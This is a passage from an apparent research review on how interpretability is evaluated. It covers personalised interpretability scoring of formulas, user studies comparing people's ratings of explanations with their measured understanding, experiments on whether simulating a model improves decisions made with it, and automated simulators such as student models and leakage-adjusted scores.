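*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single score from the 2020 survey with a separate score for each user. In its system, ML-PIE, a genetic-programming search evolves formulas in the background while the user looks at two of them and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. One pair in the paper consists of (ln|x₁₂| + x₄) × x₄, which has a size of 6, and a formula of size 19 with a cube, a logarithm, a maximum and a fraction. A neural network gives every formula an interpretability score, and the search optimizes both this score and accuracy. Each click adjusts the network, so the user's preferences influence which formulas survive.

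The network receives six numbers about each formula: the four features behind φ (the 2020 score), the number of constants and the number of different variables. After each choice, the system calculates:

loss = l × (score of first formula − score of second formula)

Here l is −1 if the user preferred the first formula and 1 if they preferred the second. Training changes the network to make the loss smaller. Suppose the network scores the first formula 0.2 and the second 0.5, but the user picks the first. The loss is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3, and training reduces it by raising the first score relative to the second. Only the order of the scores matters, so users never have to give a formula a mark out of ten. (Survey researchers usually analyse such choices with a statistical model for paired comparisons.)

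Users will answer only a limited number of questions, so the system tries to ask about the formulas from which it will learn most. It scores each formula ten times, switching off a random part of the network each time. If the ten scores vary widely, the network's estimate is uncertain, and the system shows the user that formula. In a trial run that used φ in place of the user, the network learned the ranking faster with this method.

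The 61 engineering students completed 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit decisions, each lasting about ten minutes. In about half of the runs, the student made at least 100 choices, spending an average of about six seconds or less on each. That is enough time to see which formula is shorter or contains a logarithm, but not to work out what either would predict. Virgolin and colleagues did not tell the students what the variables stood for or ask them to work out what the formulas meant. The choices therefore mostly show which formulas looked harder, and are almost no evidence about decomposability.

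Personalised searches found somewhat less accurate formulas. Halfway along the range from the most accurate formulas to the most interpretable, their average test error on the Boston data was 28.9, compared with 25.0 for searches that used φ and 24.2 for searches that used length. Virgolin and colleagues suspected that the network's scores were too noisy to guide the search well, since they varied at random and changed as the student clicked.

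After each run, the student compared formulas from their own search with similarly accurate ones from earlier searches that had used φ or length, without knowing which was which. At the halfway point, where the formulas were already simple, it made little difference which search they came from. Preferences appeared among more complex formulas. If the reported percentages are gaps between the two shares of votes, the results were:

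| Personalised formulas compared with those found using... | Boston housing | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| φ | almost 15 points ahead | 10 points ahead |
| Length | 20 points ahead | about 7 points behind |

Virgolin and colleagues called the students' preference for personalised formulas "only marginal", and it may be due to chance. If each of the 49 Boston runs contributed one choice, a lead of 20 points is about 29 or 30 votes to 19 or 20. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven roughly one time in five. On the German data, the personalised formulas lost to those found by minimising length, which the team attributed to the simplicity of the German formulas. Even the more complex examples contained only arithmetic, so minimising length was probably enough.

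### Simulated users and a less favourable result

To extend the system to decision trees and rules, Nadizar and colleagues replaced the six features with more general descriptions of a formula's operations and variables. The shortest description lists how often each one appears, plus a few facts about the formula's shape. For the 13 variables of the Boston data and the seven operations in the study, this takes 24 numbers. Counting the operations and variables separately at each level of the formula's tree takes 87 numbers, and recording which one is at every position takes 315.

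They first tested these descriptions on simulated users, programs that choose between formulas by a fixed rule. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could check whether the network recovered it. One simulated user preferred shorter formulas and another followed φ. The other three added up randomly drawn penalties for a formula's ingredients, which were likely to be larger for logarithms and maximums. One of these three gave an ingredient the same penalty everywhere, while for the others the penalty depended on the ingredient's level in the tree or its exact position.

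The network learned the preference for short formulas most easily. The 24-number description generally did best when there were few choices to learn from, although the differences were not statistically significant. It could not fully capture preferences that depended on position, because it only counts what a formula contains and so is the same for x₁ + ln x₂ and x₂ + ln x₁. The 315-number description could capture more of these preferences, but only after many more choices. Asking about the formulas with the least certain predictions, as the 2021 system did, outperformed asking about random ones only after 200 to 400 choices.

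Nadizar and colleagues connected the network to a search and tested it with simulated users. In seven out of ten comparisons on new data, users with different preferences got formulas that differed significantly in accuracy. Users who started slowly or slowed down halfway got results about as good as those who kept a steady pace. But a simulated user who answers every five seconds makes about 120 choices in ten minutes and never contradicts an earlier one.

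The researchers then recruited 42 unpaid students of engineering and computer science and asked each to do two runs, again about ten minutes long, one on the Boston data and one on the heating needs of buildings. The students made barely 50 choices per run. In the blind comparison afterwards, which now allowed them to call two formulas equal, they tended to prefer the formulas from searches that used φ or length over their personalised ones.

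Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the network had too few choices to learn from. This is plausible, because the network still often failed to predict which formula a student would pick, and in the simulations it ranked formulas poorly with fewer than 50 choices. They report that students who made many choices did prefer the personalised formulas. However, these students may also have been more careful or more comfortable with formulas, so the extra choices may not be why they preferred them.

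The larger description is another possible reason. The network had to learn from four times as many numbers as in 2021 (the follow-up says the earlier system used four features, but the 2021 paper lists six), and it received about half as many choices. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't show which was responsible. A study that kept the six features and collected only 50 choices could separate the two effects.

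The students' lack of expertise in housing or heating can't explain why the result reversed, since the students in the 2021 study weren't experts either. Their lack of expertise may help explain why personalisation brought so little benefit in both studies. People who don't know what the variables mean can react only to a formula's appearance, and on average the students in 2021 largely agreed about appearance. The reversal may be smaller than it seems, because the 2021 advantage could have been due to chance.

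The result is mildly encouraging for φ, but it doesn't show that φ is better than length. Students compared each of these fixed scores with the personalised one, but didn't compare the two with each other. The personalised network had also started from 20 pairs of formulas labelled by φ, so φ may have done better only because a steady score guides a search better than a noisy, partly retrained version of it. No one tested whether the students could work out the outputs of the formulas they preferred.

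### Ratings and test scores from the same people

To find out whether such judgements track understanding, researchers have to collect judgements and test scores from the same people. Hase and Bansal did this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, giving 39 tests and more than 2,100 predictions.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output first without an explanation of the original case, then with one. While they could see the explanations, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well each one showed why the model had produced its output.

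Besides LIME, the study included four other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the same output whenever it applies. Prototype shows the most similar known case. Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the output flips, and Composite combines all four methods. The gains below are in percentage points and cover both tests:

| Explanation | Film reviews: gain | Film reviews: rating | Income data: gain | Income data: rating |
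|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the two kinds of data and analyzed the two tests separately, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points (±8.6) on the counterfactual test but showed no gain on the forward test. They suggested that people may need to see these explanations next to the case in question. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from the explanations, which some said was difficult.

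The ratings would have predicted these results poorly. On the income data, students rated Composite almost as highly as LIME, but it improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. Five methods are too few to establish a pattern, so Hase and Bansal also compared individual ratings with individual answers on the counterfactual test. They estimated that when a rating was 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct answer differed by between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for the income data.

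Both ranges include zero, but they are also consistent with a useful relationship. At the upper end, accuracy would be about 15 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 3, which is more than any gain in the study. Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out an association. Their analysis also relates ratings to whether the final answer was right, not to whether the explanation improved it. A student who could already predict a case might give an unhelpful explanation a low rating and still answer correctly.

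One of their examples suggests why an explanation can seem good and still not help. The model had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the output for a version in which "bittersweet" had become "teary" and some other words had changed too. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it gave them no information about the new output. An explanation may show why the model gave one output, which is what the rating scale measures, without covering the case used in the test.

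### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a model's individual predictions make people think they understand the whole model when they don't. They adapted a procedure from the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who had found that people lowered their estimates of their own knowledge after having to explain something or apply what they knew. Rozenblit and Keil studied devices and natural phenomena such as tides, and later researchers found the same effect with social and policy topics such as voting.

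Rozenblit and Keil's explanation of why people overestimate their understanding is directly relevant to decomposability. People who can name a system's main parts often assume they understand how the whole system works, although they know little about what happens inside each part. They also have no clear idea what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't tell how far they are from one.

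Participants played private lenders. They saw loan applications in a table, together with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The researchers used SHAP to colour the cells of the table red where a detail raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. Forty people took part in video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

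| Average self-rating after... | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the crowd workers feel they understood the model better. But they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, and the moderated group answered 2.85, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing down how the model worked significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group. That group spent an average of 11 minutes on the writing, while the crowd workers spent under 7. After seeing their results, the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

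Answering the questions did not significantly lower the ratings in either group. People got most answers wrong and apparently didn't notice until someone told them. This casts some doubt on φ, which treats the confidence people report when they answer as evidence that they understand a formula.

The size of the final drop is harder to interpret. Almost anyone would lower their self-rating after learning that they had got only three out of eight questions right, and an easier test would have produced higher scores. The results show that participants overestimated their understanding, but not how large the overestimate would be with another model or set of questions.

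### When ratings follow performance

A newer experiment reproduced the gap only in part. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict whether an AI, which was actually a simple rule, would assign each curve to class A or class B. Each curve contained one meaningful peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random ups and downs of a similar size, and a heat map highlighted where to look. The researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted 20 more without it, and then rated the explanations.

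With fully correct highlighting, people predicted 69% of the outputs correctly, and their ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy. The other three groups had accuracies of 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, and their ratings did not correlate with accuracy. This is a problem for surveys that use ratings to find out which explanations are good, because the ratings were informative only when the explanations were already correct.

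The ratings failed to track scores partly because most people in the two groups with the worst highlighting seem to have been guessing. Pure guessing on 20 questions gives scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviations were around 13, so there were few real differences in understanding for the ratings to reflect. The group with 85% correct highlighting is stronger evidence against ratings. Its scores had a standard deviation of 18 points, so some members must have understood much more than others, but their ratings did not show which ones.

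The test scores weren't a perfect standard either. When Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern the AI used, some who accurately predicted its outputs described the wrong pattern. Even with fully correct highlighting, only 14 of 51 people named the peaks and valleys. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared three tests of how well people understood systems that recommend things to groups. People were most accurate at spotting errors, though that test had only two possible answers and the others had at least four. They found counterfactual questions much harder than simulation questions and took about twice as long to answer them. Ratings that match one test may therefore not match another.

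People may also understand more than they report. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which explanations that exposed a model's workings improved people's measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they felt they understood. Asking only for people's opinions would not have revealed the improvement.

Ratings are a better guide to how hard something is to read. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand matched how well they understood the information it stated explicitly. They rated a picture of the model's decision regions as easy and a display of the model's structure as hard, and they understood the picture better. Lage's participants also gave higher difficulty ratings to the rule sets that took them longer. But the 2023 study also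 found that people read things into explanations that were left unspecified, and someone who does that may still find the explanation easy.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared a chatbot meant to correct this kind of over-interpretation with a plain statement of what an explanation does and doesn't cover. People found the chatbot more useful, but did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. For explanations that showed the importance of each input, chatbot users were also more satisfied with the level of detail than people who saw only the statement. A survey of the same participants could therefore show a benefit or no benefit, depending on whether its questions were about usefulness, detail or ease of understanding.

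*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which mostly restated facts from the instructions. It concludes that researchers should not rely on people's ratings without also using an objective measure. Its participants knew little about machine learning or the subject of the task, and it cites evidence that subject experts' ratings are more informative. Kaur's data scientists were confident about their charts but missed most of the planted problems. That result doesn't contradict this evidence, because they were experts in building models, not in the census data. Doctors or loan officers might judge a model in their own field more accurately, provided that, unlike the students who chose between formulas, they know what its variables mean.

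## Whether people who can predict a model also use it better

People seldom need to predict a model's output, because they can run the model. Being able to predict it might still help them decide when to follow its advice, when to overrule it, and which of two models to rely on. For example, a manager who knows the bicycle formula also knows that it ignores road closures, and can lower the forecast on the day of a marathon. Experiments that measured what people did with a model give this idea much less support than some researchers assume. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for instance, uses simulation scores to approximate how useful explanations are to people, and treats a positive correlation between these scores and people's own evaluations of usefulness as established.

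### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants, in a paper that first appeared in 2018 and reached its final version in 2021. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but the model used all eight for some people and only two for others. The researchers also showed some people the model's coefficients and hid them from the rest, which made four groups. The visible two-feature model was:

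price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The team chose apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Except on one unusual apartment, any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

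- Simulation error is the distance between a person's guess at the prediction and the actual prediction.
- Deviation is the distance between the person's own price estimate and the model's prediction. On ordinary apartments, a small deviation was better, because the model was more accurate than the participants.
- Error correction is the same distance for an apartment that the model badly overpriced, where a large deviation was better.

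The main test of error correction used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 was for the second and third bathrooms.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The table gives approximate effect sizes in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics and group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

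| Effect | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error: visible two-feature model against the other three groups | 0.88 lower | 0.98 lower | not measured | not measured |
| Deviation on ordinary apartments: visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature model | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) | not tested |
| Correction of the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden coefficients | 0.19 less | 0.34 less | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.37 less (without a warning) |

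People who saw the small model's coefficients were much better at predicting its output. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting its mistake.

Visible coefficients did not always help people simulate the model either. People who saw all eight coefficients had larger simulation errors than any other group, including those who used the same model without seeing its coefficients. Perhaps they tried to calculate the prediction and made arithmetic mistakes, while the others guessed from the predictions they had already seen.

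The result for deviation is less clear than the table suggests, because the planned comparison changed both the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. When the effect of seeing the coefficients is isolated using the paper's appendix, people who saw them deviated from the model slightly more in the first experiment and slightly less in the third. Both effects were about 0.15 standard deviations, too small to argue strongly for or against showing the coefficients.

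Having any model at all made more difference. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than a fifth group without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model. But the group without a model came closer to the true price of a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000 and that the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million.

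### Why seeing the formula hid its mistakes

People who could see that every bathroom added $350,000 should have been suspicious of a high price for a small apartment with three bathrooms, but they weren't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. One was information overload, where people paid so much attention to the numbers on the screen that they overlooked the odd layout. The other was anchoring, where people shift their estimates towards a number they already have in mind.

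In the first two experiments, people estimated prices while looking at their own guess at the model's prediction. Those who could simulate the model guessed high, which may have pulled their estimates up. Those who couldn't see the coefficients seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed low and had a better anchor. If this is right, being able to simulate the model was part of what made people worse at correcting it.

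In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1 million has moved $200,000 of a possible $700,000, which gives the prediction a weight of about 0.29. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. The gap in error correction disappeared. Both explanations predict this, because people had already looked at each apartment without a formula to distract them and were now anchored on their own first estimate.

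In a pilot for this experiment, people saw the model applied to earlier apartments before making a first estimate for the next one. Those who were shown the model's two coefficients made first estimates closer to its prediction, which they had not yet seen, than those who were not shown them. They had probably learned the model's price per bathroom and per square foot. Such knowledge helps people predict the model, but it also makes them less useful as an independent check on it, because their own estimates start to follow the model's.

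The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, dropped the simulation question, so participants had no simulated price to anchor on. For two overpriced apartments, half of the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap vanished for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, it fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer significant, but a drop of that size could be chance.

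This is good evidence that people were overlooking the layout, or at least not using it. But two coefficients and a constant are not much information to cause overload. Seeing the price added up may instead have made it look justified, and prompting people to consider the layout would counteract that too. An experiment that filled the screen with irrelevant numbers could distinguish the two explanations.

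The team suggested that designers could automatically flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them. None of these changes would make the model harder to simulate for anyone who wanted to.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

In the apartment experiments, the same people predicted the model's output and then used the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gave the two tasks to different people to see whether the same explanation would do best in both. Each group saw 24 pictures of meals. In the prediction task, 183 people said whether an AI would judge a plate's fat content to be above a given percentage. In the decision task, 102 people made that judgement themselves, and most of them could see the AI's recommendation.

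The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were of two kinds. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar and left people to draw their own conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Each person who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
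| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

Neither explanation led to clearly better prediction scores. In the decision task, people caught significantly more of the AI's mistakes when shown the similar plates, yet most preferred and trusted the version with the ingredient list. People in the prediction task had preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

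Buçinca and colleagues attributed the reversal to effort. People in the prediction task had to study the explanation to predict the AI, so they preferred the version that took less effort. In the decision task, people could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that people did this more often with the ingredient lists, which took more thought, and that the lists may also have made the AI look more competent.

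A follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, which presumably made them pay attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. But the eleven were mostly graduate students working in person, so they differed from the earlier participants in more than attention.

The experiment is stronger evidence against using preferences from a prediction task than against simulatability itself. Participants in the prediction task saw each plate's true fat content. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, they could have scored 75% by assuming it was always right, without reading the explanations, but they scored 64%. A test on which people can do better by ignoring the explanations is unlikely to show which explanation makes an AI more predictable. To avoid this problem, Hase and Bansal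 had balanced their cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

Which explanation is better for decisions also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the percentages in the table give about 74% correct decisions overall with the similar plates and 73% with the ingredient lists. If the lists' 3-point advantage on correct recommendations is real, they would lead to more correct decisions than the plates once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time.

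### Choosing the more accurate model

People also use explanations to decide which model to trust. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate.

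For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the 1 to 19 features that mattered most to the prediction. Depending on the group, the bars came from ridge or lasso regression (two forms of linear regression), from SHAP, or, as a placebo, from a random number generator. Some groups saw models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with eight more features, most of them categorical.

| Source of the bars | Correct, 19 features | Correct, with eight more |
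|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information, so people who saw them should have been right about half the time. Dinu and colleagues tentatively suggested that the 60.2% arose because the screen also showed each model's error on the listing. The instructions told people not to choose on that basis alone, but some probably did. Picking the model with the lower error gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs with 19 features and six of the ten with the additional features, almost exactly the scores in the placebo groups.

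SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points better than a coin flip but only about 9 points better than the placebo, which showed random bars. Ridge regression with the additional features scored 13.5 points below the placebo, so its charts may have distracted people from a more useful clue. Without a placebo, whatever people worked out from the rest of the screen would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

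Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features in the chart affected people's choices. They estimated the effect at 0.02 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). The number could still matter. If the estimate is for one additional feature, the interval implies that going from 1 feature to 19 could change someone's chance of being correct from 50% to anywhere between about 37% and 75%.

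They contrasted this result with the finding that people simulate a two-feature model better, and questioned whether simulatability is an appropriate proxy for interpretability. But they didn't ask anyone to simulate a model, and they varied the length of the chart, whereas the apartment experiments varied the number of features in the model. Both findings can be true. A person may find a short formula easier to calculate and still not know whether it is accurate, because accuracy depends on how well the formula matches the world.

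### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the case

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this distinction in mathematical form. They treat the ability to predict a model's output as a proxy, and propose to value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They start with the most that anyone could gain:

possible gain = best average payoff using the details of each case − best average payoff without them

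In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none, and 0.5 for not doing one. Using a set of chest X-rays and patient records, they estimated the possible gain at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff a doctor could achieve without looking at the individual patient. If the possible gain is close to zero, no explanation could improve decisions much, so a failure to improve them is little evidence against the explanation.

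Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner who has all the details of a case gains nothing from an explanation calculated from those details and the model's prediction. Such explanations can help people only by making information easier to find or use. Knowing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom makes its output easier to work out, but the buyer of a three-bathroom apartment still has to judge what the third bathroom is worth.

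A recent meta-analysis covered 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. On average, the explanations did not significantly improve decisions. The meta-analysis included explanations of every kind, so some may not have made the AI easier to predict.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, people made slightly better predictions when they could see how a model worked, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 280 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with access to an additive model that used six inputs, including temperature and time of day. Those who saw the model's curves were off by about 109 bikes on average, and those who did not were off by about 116. The experiment did not test whether the curves helped people predict the model, so it can't show whether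 better simulation caused the small improvement.

Information about when an AI is likely to fail may be more useful than information about how it works. People can use a warning that an AI is unsure without knowing how it reaches a decision. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people without an AI classified 78% of cases correctly, and people who saw only the AI's decisions did about as well, at 79%. Those who also saw its confidence reached 82.5%, and those who saw its assessment of itself reached 81.5%, both significantly better than people without an AI. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI, though this was measured only by self-report.

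*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2019 research on people's mental models of AI as showing that decisions can improve when people understand the AI's reasoning. Researchers would have to compare individuals to find out whether simulation is the kind of understanding that helps. The apartment experiments collected the right data for this, since the same people simulated the model and then used it, but the published comparisons are between groups. They show that a display can improve simulation without improving decisions, but they don't show whether the best simulators made better decisions than the worst. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes another suitable design, in which people play a surveillance game with an AI agent and also answer questions about what it would do, such as whether it would favour a distant cluster of targets over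 a single one nearby.

These results are also limited because Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Buçinca and Dinu all recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, warns that crowd workers may not be representative when tasks are complex. An estate agent, for example, would probably notice a third bathroom whether or not the screen showed the model's formula. The review also warns that many studies use simulated AIs instead of real ones.

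### Simulation as a lower bound

Defenders of simulatability can accept most of this evidence, because they don't all claim that simulation leads to good decisions. Friedler and colleagues presented their tests as a lower bound on understanding. A person who can't work out a model's output for one input, or say how a small change to the input would affect the output, should not count as understanding the model locally. Passing the tests shows only that minimum. In 2026, Baer and colleagues similarly argued that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions in practice if it doesn't help people predict an AI in a simple task where they have no prior intuition to rely on.

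The argument works better for understanding than for use. In the apartment experiments, people given a hidden eight-feature model simulated it poorly, but it still helped them price ordinary apartments. In the meal experiment, people who received the AI's recommendations without explanation were right 68% of the time, compared with 46% for people with no AI. Failing a simulation test therefore doesn't mean someone will use a model badly.

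Friedler and colleagues also defend testing simulation on the grounds that some jobs consist of it. In their example, a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score does the same task as a participant in the test. So do field workers who apply a decision rule without a computer, a case that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention as a reason to prefer small, transparent models.

This defence applies when a system fails to follow its own rule, for example because a clerk typed in the wrong age. Simulation catches that kind of error, and *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* tested this ability by asking people whether a restaurant recommendation was the one that the system's rule should have produced. But a system can also follow its rule correctly and still give a bad answer, as the apartment model did, and simulation doesn't catch that. Someone who calculates the price of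 the three-bathroom apartment will get about $1.5 million, the same as the model, and may take the match as confirmation.

The people who build a model can check its visible parts for bad rules before anyone relies on it. When designing their experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they invented an apartment to exploit this. They had time to study the formula and were looking for a weakness, while their participants had to estimate the apartment's price and get through eleven others.

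## Programs and language models in place of human participants

Simulation tests need many answers, and people are slow and expensive to recruit. Hase and Bansal collected roughly 2,100 predictions from students, which were too few to distinguish a small benefit from none for most explanations. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of people, and it made roughly 490,000 predictions for about $7.

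Testing a program in place of a person differs from using a structural measure such as inference time, because the program takes the same kind of test a person would. If the program predicts a model's behavior better with an explanation than without one, the explanation must contain information the program can use. But people may be unable to use that information, and they may need information the program already has.

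### Training a second model on the explanations

One way to automate the participant is to train a second model, called the student, to imitate the model being explained, called the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues (2022) trained one student on examples of the teacher's outputs, and another on the same examples plus explanations, such as a score for how much each word mattered. They then compared how often the two students matched the teacher on new inputs:

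value of explanations = accuracy of student trained with them − accuracy of student trained without them

This is simulation gain with a program in place of the human participant. Neither student sees explanations during the test, so neither can copy answers from them.

The measured benefit of explanations depends on how many examples the students get. Suppose the bicycle company has a neural network that labels days as busy or quiet. After 200 examples, a student with explanations might match the network on 85% of new days and a student without them on 80%, a benefit of five percentage points. After 20,000 examples, both students might reach 95%, so the same explanations would show no benefit.

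Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to translation from German, French and Arabic into English. Their explanations were maps of how much each source word contributed to each translated word. They fed these maps into the student's attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines which words it draws on at each step. Maps from the teacher's own attention were among the most helpful, while maps from several popular gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, helped less.

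They also trained another network to reproduce each method's maps. The maps it reproduced more accurately had also helped the student more. So the test seems to favour explanations that this type of network can easily learn to produce. That is reasonable when one network teaches another, but people don't use an attention mechanism to read a map.

Unlike Pruthi's students, these students also received the maps while translating new sentences. The researchers calculated the maps from the translation that the student was supposed to produce, so the maps could contain hints about it. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore used the scores only to compare explanation methods with each other.

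### Explanations that give away the answer

Written explanations can leak the answer more directly. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, generate explanations for a program that diagnoses chest X-rays. One human-written explanation in their source data reads "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema." Someone asked to guess the program's diagnosis could copy it from that sentence without learning what in the image led to it. Because the team could not properly check explanations in which an automatic labeller found no evidence for the diagnosis, they removed them.

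Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They trained a language model as the simulator and tested it on each case in three ways: with the input alone, with the explanation alone, and with both. If the simulator gets the model's output right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the simulation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and average the two:

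adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. In those cases, the explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. In the other ten, it lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary simulation gain is 35 points, but the adjusted score is only 15, because the ten non-leaking cases together count as much as the 90 leaking ones.

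This weighting prevents a method from scoring well just by giving away the answer in most cases. It also makes the score noisy when one group is small. In the example, one more correct answer among the ten non-leaking cases would raise the adjusted score by five points.

The correction also doesn't distinguish a good explanation from one that simply gives away the answer when both reveal the output. "The lungs show fluid around the heart and in the lower lobes" describes evidence, but it would count as leaking if a doctor could infer the diagnosis from it.

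### Testing a language model's explanations of itself

Large language models can explain their own answers and take the place of human participants, so researchers no longer have to train a simulator for each task. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used language models in both roles to measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

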